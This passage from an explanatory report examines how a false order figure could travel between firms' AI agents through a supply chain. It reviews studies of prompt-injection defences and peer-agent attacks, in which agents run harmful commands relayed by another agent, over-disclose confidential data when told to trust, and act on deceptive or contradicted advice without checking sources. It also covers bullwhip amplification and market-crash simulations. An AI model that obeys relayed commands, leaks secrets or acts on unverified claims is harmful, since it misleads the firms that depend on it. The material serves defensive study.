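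The results apply most directly to the remarks field, because free text has a style, can mention titles and can imitate an instruction from the supplier's own staff. Another firm's agent and a web page can both sound official in these ways, but whether the agent gets more trust for the same words is a separate question.

A number like 14,000 has no writing style, but it comes with a field name, and field names resemble the one-word labels that shifted GPT-5.5's answers so much. A model may give more weight to a number in a field called "confirmed demand" than to one in a field called "example forecast". This is a guess, because a multiple-choice answer that a model can copy is quite different from a quantity in a production plan. A supplier could easily test it by sending its agent the same order under different field names before using the agent with customers.

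In some respects the supplier's agent is worse off than the models in the experiments. GPT-5.5 could answer most of its questions without help, and Tang and Lin's models were given the relevant evidence. The supplier's agent can calculate that the increase is 40%, but it has nothing to check the demand figure against.

Training against known attacks may not help much. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist many attacks because they recognise familiar patterns, such as a request to send out a file of passwords, and not because they correctly identify who is speaking. An attacker's request for 4,000 more castings doesn't match any such pattern, because it looks like the requests the agent is there to process.

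### What a strict format can remove

If senders influence the model through free text, a firm could remove that text by requiring messages to follow a strict schema, a format that allows only certain fields and limits each to certain kinds of value. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for this approach.

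One design splits the work between two agents, so that the first reads the untrusted text but can't take any action, and the second acts without ever seeing the text. The first may pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold an instruction. In one test, a shopping agent had to choose products on a site where attackers could plant commands in customer reviews. The first agent turned each review into two whole numbers, which rated how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. No attack succeeded in any of the three tests, and the agents remained useful.

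The castings supplier could do the same. Its reading agent would pass on the part number, the quantity, a start date, an end date and a reason from a fixed list. A remark such as "only until the second line reopens" could become the reason "temporary", plus an end date if the customer gives one. The acting agent would miss some of the detail, but no wording in the remark could give it a new instruction. This protection is more dependable than training or warnings because it doesn't require a model to recognise an attack.

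However, it doesn't protect against false values. Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave misleading or bogus inputs out of scope. A fake review full of praise can still earn a high score, and a false value of 14,000 passes as easily as a true one.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, tried a looser version. A model first states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, and then extracts only that from the incoming text. When the agent needs a longer passage, a second step removes any words that would trigger an action. Together the two steps cut the average success rate of attacks from between 8% and 10% to below 1% in three models. But even with no attack, the share of tasks that one model, gpt-oss-120b, completed fell from 62% to 48%, or to 44% with the steps in the opposite order. Yu and colleagues also describe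 an attack that their method would miss. An agent looks up a doctor's email address to send him a payment and finds the attacker's address in its place. The method would let the address through because it has the right format and the agent was supposed to make a payment anyway.

A stricter rule can stop some substitutions of this kind. In *CapLite* (2026), ordinary program code checks before each action that the recipients, accounts and amounts exactly match values in the user's request. If a buyer at the castings supplier tells its agent to order 20 tonnes of metal from a named firm, no text in that firm's reply can change the tonnage or the recipient, though it can still influence dates and free text.

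This works because the supplier's employee stated the values beforehand. But nobody at the supplier had stated 14,000 before the schedule change arrived, because the message was meant to supply a new figure. A rule requiring an exact match would therefore block every genuine change along with the false ones.

Removing free text can also remove a useful warning. The car-parts maker might write that the new figure is provisional and still needs the purchasing director's approval, and models respond to such doubts. When Tang and Lin added to their description of the expert that the expert might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. A good schema would give doubts their own field, much as an X12 schedule marks a quantity as firm. But the sender fills in that field too, so a careless or dishonest buyer can still mark 14,000 as firm.

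## Do agents check other agents less than people or web pages?

The castings supplier's agent could get the figure 14,000 from a person's email, a document or the car-parts maker's agent. In a 2025 experiment, more language models carried out a harmful request when another agent passed it on than when it came from a user or a document. But the researchers had told the receiving agent that other agents would give it work. Also, when models only have to answer a question, they follow human experts more than they follow other models. Better evidence supports the narrower claim that agents rarely check what other agents tell them.

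### The same request by three routes

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models the same harmful request in three ways. In the first test, a user sent it directly to an agent that could run commands on a computer. In the second, the agent found it hidden in the text of a document while answering an innocent question. In the third, the peer test, one agent read the hidden text but could not carry out the request, and passed it to a second agent that could.

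| Route | Models that complied at least once | Combinations of model and wording that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from a user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Through a retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Through a peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it obeyed a peer even once across six wordings of the request, each run up to three times, so the 100% doesn't mean that the models always obeyed. The last column counts each wording separately, using their detailed results.

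Six models complied with more wordings from a peer than from a user, seven with the same number and five with fewer. Most of the increase came from the four models that had best resisted the direct request. Llama 4 refused all six direct wordings but complied with four from a peer. Claude 4 Sonnet went from one to four, Claude 4 Opus from two to five and Gemini 2.5 Pro from three to five. The peer route made little difference to models that were already easy to fool.

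### What else changed between the routes

The agents' standing instructions differed between the direct test and the peer test, although Lupinacci and colleagues argue that trust between agents was the only relevant difference because they built the agents in the same way each time. In the direct test, the instructions said that users' requests could contain text, explanations or commands. In the peer test, they said that other agents would invoke the agent to complete specific operations, so a model that did what another agent asked was following its owner's instructions.

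The request also changed. When it came from a user or a document, it included demands for immediate obedience, some in capital letters. The first agent in the peer test left these out and passed on the bare command. Lupinacci and colleagues see this as a sign of how much agents trust each other, since the second agent needed no persuading. But leaving out the demands also removed the clearest warning signs. A fairer comparison would have included a user who sent the bare command, but none of the six direct wordings was a bare command.

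The results also depended on the agents' permissions. In the main tests, the agent that received the command could run almost anything an ordinary user of the computer could. The researchers then gave three of the models a tool meant only for a simple network check. The direct request and the poisoned document still worked against all three, but the peer route worked against none, because the second agent took only the part of the message that the tool needed. With a more flexible tool, the peer route worked against all three. A narrow tool, like a strict message format, wouldn't stop a message with a false quantity.

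Finally, both agents belonged to one system with one owner. An owner may reasonably want its agents to obey each other, but the supplier's agent has no duty to obey a customer's agent. The experiment can't show whether a model would obey an agent outside its own system as readily as one inside it.

The exact rates are not stable. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) quotes success rates from the same study of 41.2% for direct requests, 52.9% for documents and 82.4% for peers, apparently from an earlier version. Peers had the highest rate in both sets of figures, but direct requests moved from third to second, and their rate more than doubled.

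### What happens when an agent's instructions tell it to trust

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave one agent confidential information and had another ask it for help with a task. In the first agent's instructions, they varied how far it trusted the second, using three levels labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In one scenario, a manager trusts a client called Jay "very much" or not at all. The researchers ran 1,488 chains of interaction across 19 scenarios.

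Over-disclosure, measured as the share of chains in which the first agent revealed more than the task required, rose with trust in all four models compared.

| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues report that task success rose with trust as well, which is the paradox in their title. The evidence for this is weak, because the success rates they give for Llama-3-8B (5%, 22% and 71%) are the same as its over-disclosure rates, and they cite the same chart for both. The paper therefore provides much stronger evidence that trust increases over-disclosure than that it improves task success.

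Some of the rise in over-disclosure also follows from the design, because a higher trust level was meant to loosen the checks on disclosure and allow more detail. Some of the disclosures may have been sensible, but the strict version of the measure counts any release of sensitive information as a failure. In one scenario, a warehouse full of gold catches fire and the manager can't move the gold alone, so giving the door code to a trusted employee seems reasonable.

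Agents over-disclosed in 41% of chains with an emergency or a request outside the usual scope, but in only 20% of those in which someone impersonated another party. Xu and colleagues think openly malicious requests, such as impersonation, were easier to recognise. A false schedule change would probably look more like an emergency than an attack, since the sender could plausibly claim that a production line is about to stop.

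Two defences reduced over-disclosure at high trust. Splitting the confidential information between several agents cut Llama-3-8B's rate from 71% to 38%, and adding a guardian agent to review messages cut it to 36%. At low trust, however, splitting raised the rate from 5% to 15%, partly because the researchers counted the extra messages between agents as slight exposure.

These results are about what an agent gives away, so they don't directly show what it will believe. Still, writing "this is a trusted long-standing customer" into an agent's instructions is risky, because that sentence may make the agent less careful in more ways than the firm intended.

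### When models prefer human experts

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that models deferred more to human experts than to other models. They gave four models three kinds of yes-or-no questions, 300 of each kind. In the first experiment, they told each model that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right about half the time, regardless of who had supposedly given it.

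In the second experiment, one human and one language model disagreed. Bajaj and Tiganj counted how often the tested model moved towards the human's answer when it changed the answer it had given on its own.

| Type of question | Followed nine experts who were wrong | Followed nine models that were wrong | Changes that went to an expert over a model | Changes that went to a friend over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
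| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

In the second experiment, models changed their answers in only 7% to 13% of cases with an expert and 4% to 10% with a friend. When they did change, they nearly always sided with the expert.

The results for friends suggest that this is a preference for expertise rather than for people. In the first experiment, a group of nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models. In the second, models that changed their answers usually sided with the other model against the friend. Bajaj and Tiganj didn't test a language model described as an expert, so their results can't fully separate the two explanations. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also suggests a preference for expertise, since its false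 claims swayed models far more often when they came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user merely believed them.

Sometimes the stated source of a message hardly affects whether a model accepts it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes a test in which models saw wrong draft answers to questions they could answer correctly alone, and only the draft's source label changed. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft came from a "teammate", 25.0% when it came from an "unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no label. For Kimi K2.6, a newer model, the rates were 4.3%, 4.3% and 8.6%. Each rate is based on only 64 to 70 questions, so the test could have missed a small effect of the label. Without a draft, the models made almost no errors, so most of the harm came from seeing a wrong answer, whatever its label.

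### How both findings can hold

The two main experiments put the other agent in very different positions. In Lupinacci and colleagues' peer test, it was in effect the receiving agent's manager, and the receiving agent's whole job was to carry out its requests. In Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, the other models were outsiders whose opinions the user quoted. A person might also obey a manager's routine request without much thought and still prefer a specialist's opinion on a factual question. Role confusion could strengthen the tendency to obey if a peer's command sounds like one from the owner.

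The experiments also measured different things. Lupinacci and colleagues recorded whether an agent acted, and Bajaj and Tiganj recorded which answer a model gave. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of agents under pressure from users, found that deference in answers and deference in actions are distinct. Repeating a claim changed the agents' answers but produced no policy violations. Claims the agents couldn't verify, such as a citation or a credential, influenced them most.

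A schedule change is both a request to act and a statement of fact, so either result could apply. The answer depends largely on how the supplier connects its agent to customers. If the supplier instructs its agent to carry out requests from customers' agents, the agent is in much the same position as the obedient agent in the peer test. If the supplier instead presents the message as information about what a customer wants and leaves the decision to its agent, the situation is closer to Bajaj and Tiganj's setting, in which models gave less weight to what another model said than to what an expert said.

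### Tests on the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Lupinacci and colleagues' comparison on newer models. The 18 models they tested all date from July 2025 or earlier, so the 94.4%, 83.3% and 100% shouldn't be read as current rates. But two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that newer models still trust other agents too easily.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied a coordinating agent that assigns work to four helpers, one of which has a harmful goal. They tested 16 systems combining eight coordinating models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with three agent programs. When another helper contradicted the harmful one, the coordinator still acted on the harmful advice in 72.0% of cases on average (range 48.0% to 100%).

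The helpers' labels also mattered. When truthful labels showed which helpers belonged to the coordinator's own model family, the coordinator obtained the harmful helper's response in 25.9% of tasks, compared with 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In the paper's worked examples, the set of models behind the labels changed too, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. In a test with one coordinating model, Mao and colleagues also attached proof that the labels were genuine, and the measured harm rose in all three programs, though only slightly in one. They think the proof made the harmful helper's label more credible.

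A wrong draft from a teammate misled Kimi K2.6 on only 4.3% of the questions it could answer alone. As the coordinator in Mao and colleagues' test, it acted on the contradicted advice every time, although its runs ended with less harm than most. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a firm shouldn't assume that a model that answers well will also act carefully.

All of Mao and colleagues' helpers worked under one coordinator. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to trade between firms. Their agents acted for different people or organisations, and each agent had its own sealed workspace, private documents and instructions. The researchers examined more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including supply-chain negotiations, with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

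No case was found in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation but didn't fetch a document or query a database again. One agent accepted a partner's quotations from websites without opening any of the sites, and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The only checks of this kind came from rules built into the exchange, such as an automatic comparison of two results.

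Agents sometimes acted on a partner's claim even after noticing evidence against it. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim to be out of stock for 18 days contradicted a warehouse list showing units available, but it gave up on the purchase anyway. Agents could also ignore a partner's valid warning. In one scenario, a security agent flagged a software package as malicious, and the agent responsible for the release shipped it regardless.

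Shekkizhar and colleagues' result is strong evidence that agents don't check each other, but it doesn't show that they check people or web pages more. Planted documents also fooled agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. In some of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, only one agent had access to the web, which limited what its partners could check. They also relied partly on automated tagging, which may have missed some checks, and they report which failures occur but not how often.

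None of these tests used agents owned and run by different companies. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, one research team set up both sides. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes attacks across simulated organisations, but most of its cases stay inside one organisation, and its models are older and smaller, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Another survey titled *SoK*, on the security of multi-agent systems, reviewed 44 works that test such systems. In 42 of them, the set of agents was fixed from the start, and in the other two, a single administrator was in charge.

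### What a good record justifies

The castings supplier has a reason for trust that most of these experiments left out, which is its history with the car-parts maker. Suppose it has received 1,000 schedule changes over the years and every one proved genuine. If false messages occur independently and at a constant rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is the solution to

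(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 1,000 messages this gives about 0.3%, so the supplier can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the car-parts maker's schedule changes are false. Treating each one like a message from a stranger would be wasteful.

The calculation assumes that the next message resembles the earlier ones, and a rise of 40% may not. If only five of the 1,000 changes were that large, only those five are relevant, and the same formula gives a limit of 45%. The record may also omit errors. If a customer orders 4,000 castings too many by mistake, then pays for them and scraps them, the supplier's books show no error. And if the car-parts maker has just replaced its planning clerk with an agent, or one model with another, the clerk or the old model wrote most of the messages in the record.

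A long record is better evidence against lies and routine mistakes than against hijacking. A customer that depends on the supplier has a lot to lose by lying, and a careless one would probably have made a visible error by now. But an attacker who takes over the car-parts maker's agent before message 1,001 inherits its reputation. The record may attract the attacker, because a partner whose messages aren't checked is more useful to hijack. Criminals who break into a supplier's mailbox exploit old relationships in the same way.

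An attacker can also build trust first. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) examines fraud in which a website gives a coding agent genuine help before exploiting the agent. In October 2025, Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration of agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent uses an ongoing conversation with another agent to slip in its own instructions.

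Models respond to another agent's track record when they are given one. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), an agent's stated reliability influenced Qwen3.5-9B more than its stated status did. This preference is sensible if the receiving firm supplies the reliability figure, but a sender's statement that it is 99% accurate is only another claim. The supplier can instead calculate the figure from its own order history, counting small and large changes separately. Systems that score a sender's trustworthiness from past behaviour need the same separation, or a score earned on hundreds of routine orders can get a single enormous one accepted.

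## How does one false message spread through a supply chain?

Once the castings supplier accepts the false figure of 14,000, it has to order more metal, and that order is genuine. It comes from the supplier, nobody has altered it, the supplier's agent has permission to send it, and its statement that the supplier plans to make 14,000 castings a week is now true. The metal seller could check all of this and find nothing wrong.

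A false message can spread through a supply chain as a cascade, a failure in which each receiver acts on the previous one's output. A false figure can grow as firms pass it up the chain, and it can branch out when one firm passes it to several partners. It can also mislead many firms at once if their agents run on the same model.

### Why orders grow along the chain

Small changes in what customers buy can become large swings in orders further up a supply chain. This is called the bullwhip effect. According to *The Bullwhip Effect* by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term. They had noticed that shoppers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders varied a lot and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more.

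The cause can be innocent. A firm keeps stock to cover its sales until the next delivery, so when it expects to sell more each week, it also needs more stock. For a while, it orders enough for the extra sales plus a one-off top-up to its stock. Its supplier sees only the total. If the supplier treats all of it as lasting demand, it adds a larger top-up of its own.

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), the same researchers worked out how large the effect must be at least. They measured swings by variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

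variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

Here *L* is the lead time in weeks, from placing an order to receiving it, and *p* is the number of past weeks that the firm averages to forecast demand. With a lead time of two weeks and a four-week average, the ratio is at least 2.5. If the firm forecasts from the latest week alone, the ratio is at least 13, so orders swing at least 3.6 times (the square root of 13) as widely as demand.

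The formula assumes that the firm tops up its stock every week to a target based on the forecast, that the lead time is fixed, and that each week's demand is independent of the last. It also assumes that the firm can return surplus stock for free, which is unrealistic, but Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in simulations. The formula is exact for a firm that holds no extra stock to cover forecast errors. A firm that never changed its target would pass demand on unchanged, with no bullwhip effect, but it could run short if demand really rose.

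When each firm sees only its own customer's orders, the ratios multiply, so three firms with a ratio of 2.5 each have a combined ratio of 2.5³, or about 16. If every firm can see the final customer's demand, the lead times add instead, so *L* becomes 6 and the ratio at the third firm is 8.5. Sharing demand data therefore reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

### The false 14,000, tier by tier

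The formula describes ordinary fluctuations, but the same way of ordering shows what one false figure can do. Suppose that each firm treats the order it receives as the new weekly demand and holds two weeks' stock. Its next order is then

new demand + 2 × (new demand − old demand).

The castings supplier used to make 10,000 castings a week and hold two weeks' metal, enough for 20,000. At 14,000 a week it wants to hold metal for 28,000, so it orders metal for 14,000 + 8,000 = 22,000 castings from an alloy maker. The alloy maker, which also holds two weeks' stock, takes 22,000 as the new weekly demand and orders 22,000 + 24,000 = 46,000 from a smelter. The smelter does the same and orders 46,000 + 72,000 = 118,000 from its ore supplier. A false 40% rise in demand has made the last order nearly twelve times the normal amount.

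The next week, the castings supplier has its extra stock and orders only 14,000. The alloy maker treats this as a fall from 22,000. The rule gives it an order of −2,000, so it buys nothing from the smelter, which had just prepared for 46,000 a week.

Real firms are rarely this naive, and a smelter could hardly multiply its output in a week. The example is still useful for comparing ways to limit the damage:

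| Order placed by | Simple rule | Castings supplier caps its order | Every firm uses a four-week average | Every firm plans from the car-parts maker's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castings supplier | 22,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 22,000 |
| Alloy maker | 46,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 | 30,000 |
| Smelter | 118,000 | 28,000 | 23,500 | 38,000 |

The cap in the table stops the castings supplier from ordering more than 20% above its usual 10,000 without a person's approval. If every firm had the same cap, none would order more than 12,000. The main drawback is that the cap also delays genuine increases.

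With a four-week average, the castings supplier buys the same extra stock but spreads the purchase over four weeks. If somebody finds the mistake after a week, the supplier has bought stock for 2,000 extra castings instead of 8,000.

When every firm plans from the car-parts maker's figure, orders grow more slowly because no firm mistakes another's extra stock orders for demand. But that figure is false, so sharing it sends the error directly to every firm, though a correction would reach them just as fast.

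The castings supplier is the best firm to check the message. If it phones the car-parts maker and learns that the true figure is 10,000, every order in the table stays at 10,000. A firm further up the chain has to trace the order back through more companies. If the alloy maker asks the castings supplier whether it really meant 22,000, the castings supplier will say yes. The alloy maker would have to ask why the order had risen and then confirm the reason with the car-parts maker, a firm it may never have dealt with.

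The error becomes easier to notice as it grows. An ore supplier is more likely to question 118,000 than the castings supplier is to question 14,000, but by the time the message reaches the ore supplier, three firms have acted on the false figure.

### Spreading to several partners

The castings supplier also deals with firms other than the alloy maker. To make 14,000 castings a week, it may book more trucks from a haulier and more hours at a machining shop. The alloy maker, the haulier and the machining shop may then all be acting on the false figure, even if it never grows.

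A simple model, similar to those used for epidemics, shows when this kind of spread dies out. In it, each firm that accepts the false figure passes it to *k* others, and each of those accepts it with probability *a*, independently of the rest. Each firm therefore convinces *k* × *a* others on average.

With *k* = 3 and *a* = 0.5, each firm convinces 1.5 others on average, and the spread grows. The tenth step alone adds about 58 firms (1.5¹⁰). Luck can still end it early. The probability *q* that it eventually dies out is the smaller solution of

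*q* = (0.5 + 0.5*q*)³,

which is about 24%.

With *a* = 0.3, each firm convinces only 0.9 others, so the spread always dies out in the end. The average number of firms affected, including the first, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

In about a third of cases, all three partners reject the figure, so it affects only the first firm. In other cases, it affects well over ten firms.

Around this point, a modest improvement in checking has a large effect. Lowering *a* from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the average from ten firms to 2.5. The spread dies out whenever *a* is below 1/*k*, so if a firm automatically informs 20 partners, each must accept less than 5% of the false messages it receives. The firm could also reduce *k* by waiting for confirmation before it passes on an unusual figure.

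The experiments on supply-chain agents don't provide realistic values for either number. Real firms also share partners, so the figure spreads more slowly as it reaches firms that have already heard it. But a haulier that hears 14,000 from two customers may take the second message as confirmation, even though both customers got it from the same source.

### When many firms run the same model

In the branching model, firms decide independently. If three partners each accept a false message with probability 0.3, all three accept it only 2.7% of the time. But if they run the same AI model and it always gives the same answer to the same message, all three accept it 30% of the time. If the first firm also runs that AI model and has accepted the message, the others will too. An attacker could also test different wordings on a copy of the AI model before sending anything.

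*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives a hypothetical example of what it calls monoculture collapse. A company has five fraud-detection agents built on the same model. All five miss a new type of fraud, and because they agree, the company is confident that nothing is wrong.

Using different models may help less than expected. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

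In a stock-trading simulation, Wang and Saxena gave each of three models 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. The researchers then simulated a market of agents that behaved the same way. The report caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

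Mixing the three models made almost no difference because all of them tended to sell. Varying when the agents made decisions helped more. When each agent made decisions at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%.

The most reliable protection came from two controls outside the models. One froze new orders after a sharp fall in price, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost too much. With both in place, no run crashed, even when half of the agents did not check for a second source. But a rule that automatically sold shares after a 3% loss made things much worse. In 400 of 450 runs, each wave of sales triggered the next and the price fell by more than half. A supplier's order cap should similarly hold an unusual order for review. It should not automatically cancel other orders, which would pass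 a new shock up the chain.

Traders in this market all see the same price and often the same news, while a false schedule change in a supply chain starts with one supplier. A false public report of a port closure or a metal shortage would be closer to the market case, because many firms' agents could read it on the same day.

### What agents did in simulated supply chains

Many experiments on ordering use versions of the beer game, a classroom exercise. In the game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next firm up and try to keep the whole chain's costs low (*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, 2026). Deliveries take time, so players often over-order.

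In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), agents ran four companies in a similar game for 12 rounds, while customers bought about 12 units a round. The tests used three small models and two fixed ordering rules, with and without a fire at the supplier. The table gives the variance of each company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

| | Retailer, no fire | Supplier, no fire | Retailer, fire | Supplier, fire |
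|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: pass on the order received | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Rule: top up to a target | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 |

Amar found that all three models amplified customer demand, largely by ordering in bursts. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then bought large lots, although the game had no fixed charge per order. The agents often shared their stock levels and forecasts in public messages, but orders still swung widely.

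The exact figures are unreliable because each average covers only three games. When Amar repeated one of Luna's games with the same customer demand and settings, the supplier's ratio went from 8.0 to 134.2. The results show that these agents can amplify demand, but not how much a given model amplifies it.

Larger models instead damped the swings in demand in normal weather in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026). The study tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol in a chain with an import port, and the ratio was below 1 at every company with every model. A rule based on how people play the beer game amplified the swings, with a ratio of 3.76 at the factory.

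One possible reason for the difference is that Joo and colleagues told every agent that customers bought between 0 and 8 units a day, with each number equally likely. An agent with this information has good reason to doubt an extreme order. The castings supplier's agent doesn't have this information about the car-parts maker's demand. Still, knowing the demand pattern doesn't always prevent amplification. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of identical agents produced a clear bullwhip effect even when demand was transparent, though with much less variation than human players. Sharing information reduced the effect for most groups.

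Six days before a typhoon might close the port, all four companies learned that there was a 50% chance of a three-day closure. A later update raised this to 70% or lowered it to 30%. Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a rule that added just enough stock at the importer to cover the expected shortage. When the update raised the risk, Terra ordered 0.9 times as much extra stock as the rule did, Sol 1.8 times, Sonnet 2.4 times and Opus 3.3 times. Retailers and wholesalers also stocked up, although they didn't receive goods directly through the port.

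On average, the warning raised costs for all four models, but the increase was statistically clear only for Opus and Sonnet. Even then, most companies' orders varied less than customer demand. Only Sonnet's ratios of order variability to demand variability rose above 1, reaching 1.47 at the importer and 1.43 at the factory when the risk increased and the port closed. An agent can therefore buy far too much without producing a visible bullwhip effect.

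The warning was honest, since the port closed half the time. But when the port stayed open, the warning resembled a false message, because the agents had prepared for a closure that never came. Afterwards, their chains held 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the chain that used the rule. All four companies received the warning directly and ran the same model, so they were reacting to shared information. The experiment doesn't show whether a false warning given to only one company would have spread to the rest.

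### Do later agents stop a false message?

Reid and colleagues describe a scenario in which nobody stops a false message. A manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a sales chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then places rush orders for enough material to make 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime and moves workers from other products, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

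The scenario is hypothetical and takes place inside one firm, which could stop all four agents as soon as it found the error. Reid and colleagues say such errors grow at each step, but here the figure stays at 105,000 and only the spending based on it grows. The scenario also assumes that every agent accepts the figure without question.

Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, tested how often later agents question what they receive. They built 975 pairs of tasks in finance, logistics and other fields. Each pair had an honest version and a version in which a legitimate participant misused something it normally controlled, such as its own description or a message it sent. In one example, a service misdescribes itself so that a coordinating agent asks it whether a payment has been approved. The agent that handles the payment may then accept the service's answer or check it against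 the records.

The researchers counted how often the deception worked at the step it targeted, and how often that success then changed the outcome of the task. They tested three models over three agent protocols: A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and the Bot Coordination Service (BCS). Depending on the model, the averages were:

| Protocol | Deception worked at its target | Successful deceptions that changed the outcome |
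|---|---|---|
| A2A | 97.6–99.9% | 82.8–85.5% |
| ANP | 87.3–91.6% | 62.8–81.4% |
| BCS | 72.2–90.5% | 82.0–97.0% |

Most successful deceptions spread, but how often they did varied greatly with the protocol and the type of deception. Among successful deceptions, messages with content that the receiver might wrongly treat as fact or permission changed the outcome about 90% of the time over A2A, but only 7% to 19% of the time over ANP. Getting a message sent to the wrong recipient was harder over ANP and BCS, but messages that were misdirected changed the outcome at least 92.7% of the time.

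When later agents did stop a deception, they had rechecked the task's rules, refused to act without evidence of permission, or written their own scripts to test a claim. This is more encouraging than the study by Shekkizhar and colleagues, who found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's claim. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues' agents could often find the relevant evidence in their own task files.

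Liu and colleagues also made deceptions less successful by adding a guard that checked whether a message had the authority for what an agent was about to do with it. In finance tasks with one model, the guard cut the share of deceptions that worked at their target from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those that changed the outcome from 65.5% to 31.2%. The share of task pairs that ran to completion fell from about 99.8% to 95.1%.

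Finding the source afterwards was difficult with the protocols' ordinary logs. Liu and colleagues scored how accurately a model could identify the responsible agent. Its score averaged 29.7% with those logs and 95.5% with records that linked each message to the agent that used it and to what happened next. Separate firms would have to combine their logs to build such records.

All the consequences in these tests were simulated, and one team ran every participant. In each run, all the agents used the same model, and so did the automated judge that assessed some of the outcomes.

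### Cascades outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a real case of a false message passing from one firm's AI agent to another's and on through a supply chain, but cascades between firms have happened without such agents. *deepbullwhip* (Arief, 2026) gives the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 as an example. A moderate rise in demand for home-working electronics led to rounds of panic ordering and double-booked factory capacity, and then to a glut that forced double-digit price cuts for memory chips by 2023. The original rise was real, but a buyer that books the same capacity twice is in effect sending a false message about what it needs.

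Arief also simulated a four-tier chip supply chain in which the variance of orders grew 427-fold, meaning that orders swung about 21 times as widely as customer demand. But the severity of the effect differed by a factor of 155 between artificial demand data and real industry figures, so the result can't be used to forecast an actual chain.

Financial markets provide a clearer case of automated systems acting on one false message. In April 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account erased $136 billion of market value within minutes. According to Wang and Saxena, automated systems traded on the tweet before anyone checked it. When they replayed the tweet with the president's name removed, DeepSeek sold in 99% of decisions and Gemini in 96%. Luna nearly always held its shares, usually because it wanted confirmation first. With the name included, Gemini sold 28% of the time,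 and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax.

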